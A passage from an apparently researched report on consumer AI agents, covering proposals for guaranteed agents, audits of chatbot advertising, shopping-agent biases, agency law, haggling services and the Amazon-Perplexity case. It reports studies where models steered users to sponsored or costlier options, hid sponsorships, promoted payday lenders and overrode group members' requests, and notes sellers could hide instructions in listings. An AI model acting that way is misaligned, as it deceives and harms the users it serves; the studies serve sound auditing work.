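One remedy is to guarantee everyone an agent of decent quality. Sharp and colleagues discuss a version called "universal basic agency". It treats access to an agent as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever their goals are, such as income or basic liberties. The agent would also have to be good enough, and easy enough to use, to make a real difference. Some people could still have better agents, or more of them.

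A government could run such an agent itself or subsidize private ones. A $20-a-month plan for each of the roughly 130 million households in the United States would cost about $31 billion a year, though a government could presumably negotiate a discount. Sharp and colleagues worry that a single public provider would weaken competition and lock people in, and they note that governments have a mixed record with digital services. Subsidies would let people choose a provider but would send public money to companies whose agents may not be loyal.

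A public agent would also have a conflict of interest whenever the other party is the government. Residents of Washington, D.C., told Pentland's group that they wanted AI to defend them against the city, and they would have little reason to trust an agent that the city supplied.

A fixed baseline would also lose value in negotiations as other agents improved, just as the buyer in the upgrade game did worse when only the dealer upgraded. The guaranteed baseline would have to rise as dealers' agents improved, and the public might end up paying for buyers' upgrades while each side kept trying to outdo the other.

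Timing is also difficult for governments. They don't yet know what people will need, but if they wait to find out, companies and their customers may settle into habits that are hard to change.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated everyday tasks in which several people share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them. Clear priorities and a designated leader helped in the budget task.

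This objection applies to people trying to cooperate. The car buyer and the dealer want different prices, so the buyer would be unwise to let one agent serve both. But Paliskara and colleagues' results suggest that a group of buyers who want to negotiate together might do better with one shared agent than with twenty separate ones.

### Matching agents by capability

Another remedy is to match agents of similar capability, even though some people would still have better agents than others. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, suggest credentials that would let agents do this, as well as baseline services. Project Deal offers some support for matching, since the estimated price was almost the same whether both sides had the strong model or both had the weak one.

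Matching seems most practical on a site for second-hand goods, where many ordinary people buy and sell. A car dealer with a superior agent has no reason to join. If dealers can see the credentials, they can also use them to find buyers with weak agents and overcharge them. A dealer could also register a weak agent and have a stronger one write its instructions. A buyer with a weak agent would have fewer sellers to choose from, which could cost the buyer more than bad haggling does.

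A platform could prevent some of this cheating by supplying the same model to both sides. But a dealer could then ask its copy what it would advise the buyer to do, and would still have its records of past sales.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a fair way to divide resources among agents. For example, everyone's agent could get the same budget to bid for appointments at a popular clinic. Rich people then couldn't outspend others, but a better agent might still bid more cleverly.

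### The comparison with human experts

Access to expert help has always been unequal, although these remedies treat unequal agents as a new injustice. Pattison and colleagues reply that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers, consultants and personal assistants. Someone who could never afford a lawyer may gain a lot from an agent that is only fairly good, even if a richer person has an excellent one. Sharp and colleagues agree that agents could narrow old gaps, for example by filling out forms and claiming benefits for people who now miss out on them. They leave open whether society should judge unequal agents more strictly than unequal access to lawyers.

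Scale is one reason to be stricter. With AI, a car dealership can put a brilliant negotiator on every sale, which it could never do with people because each can handle only a few deals at a time. The reply is also stronger for some tasks than for others. An agent that spots an illegal fee saves its user money no matter how good the dealer's agent is. When the two agents haggle over the price, the buyer's result depends on both of them, and a buyer with a fairly good agent could still pay more than buyers did when both sides haggled for themselves.

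## Audits and legal analysis of whom the advisor serves

Even a very capable advisor is little use to the car buyer if it works for someone else. The company that runs it may earn more when the buyer chooses one car over another, or a dealer may pay to have its cars recommended. A dealer may also word its listings to sway AI systems, so that even an advisor nobody has paid picks the wrong car. Or the advisor may misunderstand what the buyer wants. In each case, the buyer sees a confident recommendation for a car that isn't the best one available.

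### Agents that people bring and agents that platforms lend

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues divide consumer agents by who controls them. A "bring-your-own" agent works for its user on many sites, such as an agent built on an Anthropic model that shops at both Walmart and Amazon. A "bowling-shoe" agent belongs to the platform where the sale takes place, which lends it to customers as a bowling alley lends shoes.

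An agent lent by the platform needs no setup and can use the platform's own data and tools. But it may steer customers toward whatever the platform wants to sell, or ignore other sellers. An agent that the user brings can compare sites and limit what it shares with each one. The user has to pay for it, however, and sites may slow it down or block it.

"Bring-your-own" is a slightly misleading name, because nearly everyone will get an agent from a company rather than build their own model. Shahidi and colleagues think competition could push companies to give agents away and earn money from advertising. An agent that the buyer brought could then have sponsors too, so it matters who pays for an agent as well as who runs it.

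Walmart's shopping assistant, Sparky, is a lent agent. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) reports that Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used Sparky spent about 35% more than those who didn't. This doesn't prove that Sparky steers anyone, since people with long shopping lists may be more likely to use it. But a company pleased by this figure has little reason to build an assistant that talks customers out of purchases.

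### Sponsored recommendations

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 language models handle a conflict between a customer's interests and those of the company that runs the chatbot. Each model played a booking assistant for a travel site that earned commissions from certain airlines. Its instructions encouraged but did not require it to favor those airlines. It could recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so bias for or against particular airlines couldn't explain the results.

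Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 50%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. All of these models now have successors.

The models steered customers who seemed well off toward the sponsored flight more often than those who seemed poor (64% versus 49%). Letting a model reason before it answered raised the rate for well-off customers by 17.5 points, so better reasoning doesn't automatically make an advisor more loyal. Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. This instruction helped with many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often when given it. A company that wants a loyal chatbot therefore has to test whether its instructions work.

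In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 still brought up the sponsored flight 81% to 94% of the time, depending on the type of customer and whether it reasoned first. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favorably than the customer's choice, yet it failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

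In the most serious test, a person in financial trouble asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had been instructed to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of ten models recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so at most 1% of the time, so a model given such an instruction can evidently still decline to recommend a harmful product.

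### What a customer can do about steering

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. In their version, the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $700, a difference of about $750. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, so a customer who always followed their advice would overpay by about $350 per flight on average.

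The researchers then added a short request to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Customer's request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
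| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Maier and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the table. But the last request also tells the model to pick the cheapest flight, and that instruction alone worked almost as well with the open models. The instruction suits flights that differ mainly in price. To ask for the cheapest acceptable car, the car buyer must first work out what makes a car acceptable, and may be consulting an advisor for that very reason. The instruction also fails if the platform never shows the advisor the cheaper option.

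Customers may also get better advice by saying less about their money. Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5 how wealthy the customer was and how much commission the site earned. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often the model recommended the sponsored flight by at most 7 percentage points. The model recommended that flight about 70% of the time to customers with $5,000 and about 90% of the time to those with $200,000. The rate was only 10% to 15% for customers with $500, who couldn't have afforded the flight.

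The replication also shows how easily these audits' results change with the method. The researchers' first attempt produced a sponsored rate of only 4.7% because of a technical setting. Other AI models classified the replies, and the open models' rate on the same replies ranged from 47% to 71% depending on the classifier. The classifiers agreed even less about whether a reply had concealed a sponsorship, so the 65% that Wu and colleagues report is much less certain than it looks. A rating service for agents, like the one Consumer Reports and Stanford plan, would need people to check many of its classifications.

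Maier and colleagues found that payday lenders came up in 96% of the open models' replies to people in financial trouble and in all 200 of the OpenAI models' replies. They counted any reply that named a lender or mentioned payday loans, even as a warning. After reading 30 replies, they estimated that fewer than 2% were miscounted this way, but 30 replies are too few to establish a figure that low. They argue that comparison tables won't help someone this desperate, and that the only protection is for AI companies to train their models to refuse.

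### Advertising in real assistants

In all these tests, the company running the chatbot told it to favor sponsors. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's advertising doesn't work like this.

According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), OpenAI says its ads are clearly labeled, separate from the answer and don't influence it. ChatGPT shows ads below its answers for some users on its Free and Go plans. Microsoft's Copilot also puts ads below the answer, but it chooses them using the whole conversation and introduces them with a short explanation of their relevance. The audits therefore show what models do when a company asks them to favor sponsors, not what these assistants do now.

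Keeping ads out of the answer seems to matter a great deal. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, one chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Of its users, 26.8% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% when the chatbot tried to persuade them. The 26.8% was not significantly higher than the share with an ordinary search page.

The persuasive chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. But people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to its rivals or described them flatly. Praise was a weaker predictor. This kind of steering is hard to catch because every sentence can be true. The five models in the experiment, which included Claude Opus 4.5, didn't differ significantly in persuasiveness. Claude's relative restraint in the flight test may therefore depend on mild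 instructions from the company.

About a third of participants had preferred their book to a $1 bonus. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points among users of the persuasive chatbots, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book gave it up.

An assistant can also steer buyers through the questions it asks, as *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explains. Suppose a platform earns a commission on a car with a huge trunk. Its assistant asks the buyer how much trunk space they need but never asks about fuel costs, which they care about more. The buyer answers honestly, and a neutral program then recommends the best match for those answers. The buyer ends up with the wrong car, even though no ad appeared and nobody changed the ranking. The study used simulated shoppers, so it doesn't show how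 often real assistants do this.

A buyer can rarely prove from a single recommendation that a chatbot steered them. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that a chatbot may recommend different products when someone repeats the same question, and that the sources it can use depend partly on its maker's licensing deals with publishers. A strange recommendation could therefore be due to a sponsor's influence, a missing source or chance.

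### What shopping agents choose

Even an agent with no sponsor reads pages that sellers and platforms control. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online store to measure how this affects an agent's choices. The agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one for a typical shopper. The researchers shuffled the products' positions, assigned badges at random, and varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews.

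They then estimated how much each feature multiplies a product's odds of selection. For GPT-4.1, the store's "Overall Pick" badge multiplies the odds by about 2.2 (e^0.802). A product with a 10% chance of selection has odds of 1 to 9. The badge raises these to about 2.2 to 9, or a chance of about 20%.

The table shows the new chance of selection for a product that starts at 10%. The top row follows from the researchers' estimates.

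| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose sponsored products, which is good for buyers. But a seller who pays for an ad usually gets a better position along with the label. With GPT-4.1, moving a product to the top row with a "Sponsored" label would still raise its chance of being chosen from 10% to about 20%.

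Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effect persisted when they received a plain list instead of a web page. Different models also favored different columns. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row instead of the bottom. A buyer with a perfectly loyal agent can therefore still get the product the store wants to sell, because the store decides the order and assigns the badges.

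Sellers can influence agents too. Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent without inventing any features. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 points. A dishonest seller could go further by making false claims or hiding instructions in the text. If every seller rewrote its descriptions, some of the gains might cancel out, but buyers would still be choosing from listings written to sway their agents.

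*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models from three companies and found all of them highly susceptible to the nudges that websites use on people. More reasoning changed which nudges worked best but didn't make the agents immune. The evidence so far is against Shahidi and colleagues' expectation that rational agents would resist these nudges.

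Agents also make mistakes that benefit nobody. When one product had a rating 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper product about 9% of the time. But the newest models in the study almost never broke an explicit instruction about budget, color or brand. Asking an agent to prioritize price also reduced the influence of badges, although a product's position still had some effect. In the main experiments, the agents were told that the shopper had no particular requirements, so the results probably overstate how easily a store could sway an agent that has detailed instructions from its user.

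Detailed instructions are harder to give for some transactions than for others. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about the commute, schools, layout, light and dozens of other things. The buyer may be unable to state all of these preferences, and the agent may misinterpret the ones the buyer does state. A good agent therefore has to recognize when to stop and ask the buyer.

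### The duty of loyalty

Human agents owe their principals a duty of loyalty. They must act in the principal's interest and follow rules about conflicts of interest. Owens and Law give the example of a real estate agent who can't represent both the seller, who wants the highest price, and the buyer, who wants the lowest.

This duty doesn't automatically extend to software. Lee (2025) notes in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law presumes the agent is human. A program can't agree to take on a duty, and a court can't make it pay damages for breaking one.

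Lee thinks the developer's role is a less familiar problem. The companies that design, build and market an agent, which Lee calls "shadow principals", keep influencing what it does while it supposedly acts for its user. Their influence is extensive but incomplete, and users can't easily see it. Lee argues that agency law can't yet deal adequately with such a party, and that lawmakers and courts should adapt that law rather than abandon it. Pentland is more optimistic because he believes existing law already gives his proposed loyal agents a duty to their users.

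In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) explain why users can't easily solve this problem themselves. People who believe they alone control an agent have no reason to look for anyone else's influence. Most people can adjust a commercial agent only by giving it instructions, while those with more skill and money can build their own. An agent that serves someone well for years earns their trust, which makes it more dangerous if its maker later changes its priorities.

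American law already covers deals made by software. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 52 states and territories have adopted. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. If a car buyer's agent agrees to a price, the contract can bind the buyer as if they had negotiated it themselves.

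The act also offers some protection against errors. Suppose a buyer and a store agree on a spending limit for the buyer's agent, and the store promises to check with the buyer before accepting anything higher. If the store skips the check and the agent overspends, the buyer may be able to reverse the purchase. This protection doesn't help a buyer whose agent stayed within the limit but chose a worse product because of a commission. The rules Consumer Reports describes determine whether a deal is binding, but they don't specify whose interests the agent must serve.

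Consumer Reports suggests a way around the problem that software can't owe legal duties. An organization such as a consumer group could operate the AI agent under its own identity, with limited permissions from the buyer. The organization would then be the buyer's agent in the legal sense, so it could owe the buyer a duty of care and promise loyalty in its contract. If the AI agent logs in with the buyer's own password instead, it may be unclear whether the buyer, the agent's provider or the store is responsible when something goes wrong. The proposal requires stores to recognize such organizations, and it depends on technical standards that don't fully exist yet.

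### Disclosure rules and fiduciary duties

Companies that run AI agents already have to follow consumer protection law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. Wu and colleagues note that this ban can cover a ranking that looks objective but secretly depends on payments. In 2020, the Federal Trade Commission brought a complaint over such a ranking against LendEDU, a website that compared financial products. A chatbot that conceals sponsorships could break the same rule.

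Disclosure is a weaker requirement than loyalty. A company can label a recommendation as sponsored and still steer the customer toward it. In the bookshop experiment, more than half of the people who saw labels and a warning still chose a sponsored book.

Owens and Law want lawmakers to hold AI agents to the same fiduciary standard as human agents, which would require AI agents to put the user's interests first. An agent booking a vacation would have to find the cheapest flight that fits the traveler's needs, even if another airline paid its developer a commission. Companies might object that they don't understand their models well enough to guarantee this. Owens and Law answer that if a company can't make its agent act in good faith, that is a reason not to release it.

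That answer is persuasive for commissions, which a company can refuse, but less so for subtler failures. No developer can guarantee that an agent will never favor the top row of a web page, and a strict standard could keep useful agents off the market because of flaws that human advisors share. It would also be hard to prove a breach when an agent's recommendations vary by chance. A narrower rule could ban hidden commissions and stop one agent from secretly serving both sides of a deal. Regulators could enforce much of this by examining contracts and payments, without working out why a model recommended a particular car.

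Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, which presents a report by Sally Hubbard, focuses more on market power. It warns that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are building agents into products that already dominate their markets. An agent that knows a person's finances, fears and habits may know better than the seller what that person would pay. A company that might profit from a higher price would then know the car buyer's $12,000 limit.

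Hubbard also calls for fiduciary duties, but only for AI agents that do the work of human agents. He also recommends audits, competition rules and privacy protections modeled on those that AI companies give their business customers. The privacy proposal seems unusually practical, because companies already offer these protections to customers with enough bargaining power to demand them.

### The case for agent advocates

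Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that people need their own agents, which they call "agent advocates". They accept that regulating AI or platforms could also reduce the risks, but think the United States is unlikely to pass such laws. An advocate would represent only its user and would run on the user's own device or an encrypted private cloud. It could compare sellers, block tracking and move the user's data to a competing service.

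They expect platforms' own agents to win by default, because platforms already have the users, data and money. An agent that has learned about someone for years would also be much harder to leave than a website. Kapoor and colleagues make three demands to change this:

1. **Public access to computing power and capable models that platforms don't own.** Advocates could run on a commercial model, but its owner might change the terms. Even the makers of open models might forbid uses that threaten their other businesses, so Kapoor and colleagues want democratic governments to fund alternatives.
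2. **Open standards for compatibility and safety.** Agents would carry credentials that identify who is responsible for them. Independent clearinghouses would watch transactions for fraud, collusion and manipulation, and give users a way to seek redress.
3. **Market rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.** Regulators could forbid platforms to block users' agents, an issue that has already reached the courts, and make it easier for people to take their data elsewhere.

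Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI is loyal, and that a company that builds advocates has the same incentive as any other to make money by steering users. They also acknowledge that earlier attempts to replace big platforms with decentralized alternatives mostly failed. They argue that agents have a better chance because they can work around the platforms' main advantage, which is that everyone already uses them. For example, an advocate could combine several messaging services into one group chat.

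There is also a good case for platforms' agents. A platform can offer one at no charge and spread the cost over millions of customers, while the advocate that Gwern envisions would cost more than $1,000 a month. The platform's agent has access to stock and delivery data, and customers don't have to give a password to another company. Large platforms also have experienced security teams. Kapoor and colleagues concede that central control makes it easier to police misconduct, and that a market of independent agents would be freer but riskier.

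The better choice probably depends on the task. When a customer wants to return a dishwasher or find the right replacement part, the store usually wants much the same thing, and its agent may do the job best. The store's interests conflict with the customer's when the customer is choosing between stores or haggling over a price. The car buyer could reasonably let the dealer's assistant book a test drive, but shouldn't tell it about the $12,000.

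## Consumer agents in use and the countermeasures of firms

Car buyers can already hire an AI to haggle with dealers. The companies that sell this service publish little about how much it saves their customers. There is better evidence about how firms respond when customers get better tools. Firms can hide their prices, block agents, automate their own replies, or stop paying attention to messages that AI has made easy to send.

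### Services that haggle and complain for people

CarEdge, an American company, sells advice and negotiation to car buyers. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Rewrites the Auto Buying Playbook From Lot to Bot* describes the AI negotiator that the company was adding to its human service. The customer picks a car and clicks "negotiate this for me". CarEdge then sets up an alias email address and phone number, which an AI agent uses to contact dealers. Once a dealer confirms a price, the customer gets an alert and works directly with the dealer.

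The alias should make it harder for a dealer to connect the inquiry with other records about the buyer. CarEdge also has six years of car price data, which gives its customers some of the knowledge about past sales that an ordinary buyer lacks. Its chief executive, Zach Shefska, says older car sites serve dealers because dealers pay them for advertising and sales leads, while CarEdge works for the buyer.

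Shefska calls the company's service "better and cheaper", though not necessarily faster. These are the company's own claims. PYMNTS does not report an average saving or compare the service's results with those of people who haggled for themselves.

Pine AI offers to argue with companies over bills on customers' behalf. A sponsored article on VentureBeat describes a system of three agents. One talks to the customer, another researches the company and plans a strategy, and the third makes phone calls, sends emails and uses the company's website. Customers also use Pine AI to report service outages and ask for lower credit card interest rates.

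Pine AI also handles appeals against insurers, according to the same article. A successful appeal could save a patient far more than a cheaper phone plan, since a denied medical claim can cost thousands of dollars. But the article doesn't report how many appeals Pine AI has filed or won, or how much it has saved anyone on a bill. Even a high success rate would be hard to interpret without knowing how often patients win appeals they write themselves.

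The best-documented case is DoNotPay, a company known mainly for helping people cancel subscriptions and fight parking tickets, according to Gizmodo's *DoNotPay Has to Pay Up Over 'World's First Robot Lawyer'*. It also advertised a "robot lawyer". In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that the company had never tested whether this AI performed as well as a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to check its work.

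The FTC's *DoNotPay letters to commenters* describes two other advertising claims covered by the complaint. DoNotPay had said that it could check a small business's website for legal violations using only the owner's email address, and that a general membership included features it lacked. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

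The commission approved the final order in January 2025. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The case was about claims the company hadn't tested, so it doesn't show how often DoNotPay's customers won, and its help with parking tickets may have worked well.

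### What success stories leave out

Accurate success stories can make a service look much better than it is. Suppose a bill-negotiation service has 1,000 customers and gets 300 of them an average discount of $120. It can truthfully advertise that successful customers save $120, but the average over all customers is only $36. If 200 of the 300 would have got the same discount by phoning the company themselves, the service produced only 100 of the discounts, worth an average of $12 across all 1,000 customers. If each customer pays a $20 fee, they lose an average of $8, though they avoid the phone call.

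The people who sign up may also differ from those who don't. Someone who pays for help with a bill may have an unusually high one, which leaves more room for a discount, or may have already tried to lower it and failed.

A company such as CarEdge could answer these questions fairly easily, because it already offers free advice, human negotiators and an AI negotiator. It could randomly assign willing customers to one of the three and publish the prices they paid. Deng's planned trial on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, has a similar design.

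### Hiding the price

Firms had to deal with better-informed shoppers long before AI agents existed. The best measurements come from sellers of computer parts around 2000. In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, Ellison and Ellison (2009) studied Pricewatch, a search engine that listed sellers of a part from cheapest to most expensive. They recorded the listed prices of memory modules hourly for a year. One firm that ran several of the listed websites also gave them its sales and cost data.

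Pricewatch made shoppers extremely sensitive to price. For the firm's cheapest modules, Ellison and Ellison estimated an elasticity of −20 or more, which means that a price increase of 1% would cut sales by about 20%. A standard rule in economics says that a seller of a single product makes the most profit when

(price − cost) / price = 1 / |elasticity|

An elasticity of −20 gives a margin of 5%. Ellison and Ellison say this kind of rule predicts margins of 3% to 6%. The firm's actual margin averaged about 12%, or $6 on a $50 module instead of the predicted $1.50 to $3.

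They attribute the difference to obfuscation, meaning practices that make prices harder to compare or make comparison less costly to the seller. At first, Pricewatch ranked sellers by item price alone. Some listed a module for $1 and added a $40 shipping fee at checkout. Pricewatch responded by capping the ground shipping fee at $11 and showing it in the list. One seller then warned that orders with standard shipping had low priority and might take two weeks to arrive. Pricewatch later ranked sellers by total price including shipping, which seemed to work for people who were happy with ground delivery.

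Some sellers also offered no warranty on the cheapest modules and charged 20% of the price for any return. A few listed prices on Pricewatch that Ellison and Ellison could not find on the sellers' own sites, and others honored the listed price only by phone. Many used a poor product to attract shoppers and then tried to sell them a better one. One site preselected several upgrades, so a buyer who wanted only the cheap module had to read the options and untick the boxes.

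Ellison and Ellison explain why competition may not stop sellers from profiting from such upgrades. A seller could cut its prices to attract more customers, but a small cut mostly attracts people who care most about price, and they may not upgrade. Suppose a seller has 100 customers, makes nothing on the basic module and earns $20 from each of the 50 who upgrade, for a profit of $1,000. If it cuts all its prices by $1, it attracts 20 more customers. If half of the new customers upgrade, profit rises to $1,080. If none do, profit falls to $880, and the seller is better off leaving its prices alone.

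An AI agent should be much better than Pricewatch at defeating these tricks. Ellison and Ellison point out that a shopper couldn't ask the search engine for a module of decent quality with reasonable shipping, return and warranty terms. A shopper can now ask a chatbot for that, and the chatbot can also read the fine print and untick the boxes.

Obfuscation may still work in the car sale, because much of the buyer's cost isn't in the car's price. Shefska calls service, financing and trade-ins the true profit centers of a dealership. A dealer could agree to $10,500 for the car and then make back $800 with an expensive loan and a low offer for the buyer's old car. An agent that negotiates only the price would report a success without counting that $800.

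The Pricewatch margins come from one firm, and Ellison and Ellison had no similar market without a search engine to compare them with. Shoppers may therefore have paid much less than before, even though sellers kept part of the gain that shoppers would have received from perfect comparison.

### Amazon and the shopping agents

A store can avoid comparison altogether by keeping agents out. The main legal test of this approach is a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store, and that Perplexity refused to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act,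 a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law.

Perplexity replied that Amazon's real concern was advertising. Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity as saying that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the ads. Amazon would have some reason to worry, since the agents that Allouah and colleagues tested were slightly less likely to choose a product labeled "Sponsored".

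In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted Amazon an injunction barring Perplexity from using AI agents or Amazon accounts to get into Amazon's protected systems. The judge also ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained this way, according to Ticong's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered the appeal.

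On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to apply the computer fraud law to AI agents. The law punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission. As McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the court held that Comet's assistant is a tool, not a person, so the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for shopping with an agent.

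The court ruled only on the meaning of "access" in this law and the facts before it, leaving open whether Perplexity is liable on other grounds. In a footnote, it added that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what the ruling means for those users, since Amazon might have legal claims against them instead of Perplexity if they are the ones who access the store.

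Amazon again asked the appeals court to block Perplexity and lost on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta, on September 20. People who sent Muse to the store got a message that an unauthorized agent violated the terms they had agreed to. On September 21, Constantin reports, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

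Some of Amazon's objections have merit. It says Muse doesn't identify itself while it browses, and a store that can't tell a customer's agent from a thief with a stolen password has a security problem. Amazon also says Muse seems to capture and store customers' login details, though Meta said when it launched Muse that the agent uses passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them.

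Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. This comparison is less convincing. A delivery app runs its own business on top of the restaurant's, while an agent that logs in for one customer is more like an assistant sent to the store with a shopping list.

Comet's users have kept their access so far, but the published rulings don't show whether they pay less than other shoppers. They might spend less by avoiding ads, or more if the agent overlooks a coupon.

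### A gap in consumer law

Other helpers have had the same trouble as Muse. Block Party, an app by the software engineer Tracy Chou, let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet. Twitter ended the app's free access, and the startup closed.

One argument in recent legal scholarship traces this weakness to the 1930s, when Congress passed major laws to protect workers, investors and consumers. The laws for workers and investors also covered the people who help them, giving unions a right to reach workers and investment advisers stricter duties to their clients. The consumer law of 1938 gave the FTC power to stop unfair and deceptive practices by sellers, but did nothing for anyone who might help a buyer. Consumers had hardly any such helpers at the time.

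On this argument, lawmakers should now protect the access of consumers' agents and hold those agents to a higher standard of loyalty. Some laws already protect access a little. California's 2018 privacy act lets people obtain their data in a form they can give to another company. Federal law also requires credit card companies to investigate when a customer disputes a charge, which makes a large company help the customer.

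A right of access would help Muse and Comet more than another ban on deceptive prices would. It would also let in agents that work for someone other than their user, so access without a duty of loyalty could leave some shoppers worse off. Stores would still need a way to block attackers, and they would be tempted to describe ordinary competition as an attack.

### Checkout inside ChatGPT

Stores can also keep control without going to court. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) reported that the service started with sellers on Etsy and OpenAI planned to add more than a million merchants who use Shopify's software. By early March 2026, only about a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through any AI tool, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from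 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch*.

OpenAI gave up on the first version that month. It said in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that Instant Checkout hadn't been flexible enough, and that merchants would now use their own checkouts while OpenAI focused ChatGPT on helping people find products. Merchants can still build apps that run inside ChatGPT.

Low demand was part of the reason. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) reports that people researched products in ChatGPT but rarely bought them there. A Walmart executive said shoppers were three times less likely to complete a purchase inside the chatbot than when they clicked through to Walmart's site. Some shoppers feared that if they bought items one at a time, they would receive five separate boxes.

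Retailers also wanted to keep their customers to themselves. One adviser to the industry told Modern Retail that stores want to show shoppers their other products, and that a store that gives up the chance to do so becomes a mere supplier. Walmart's replacement puts its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. Shoppers may therefore start with an assistant they chose and finish with one the store controls.

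CarMax, a large used-car dealer, launched a ChatGPT app in February 2026 that shows its stock and prices. The app could help the car buyer find out what similar cars cost, but it presumably won't suggest a cheaper dealer.

### Automated replies

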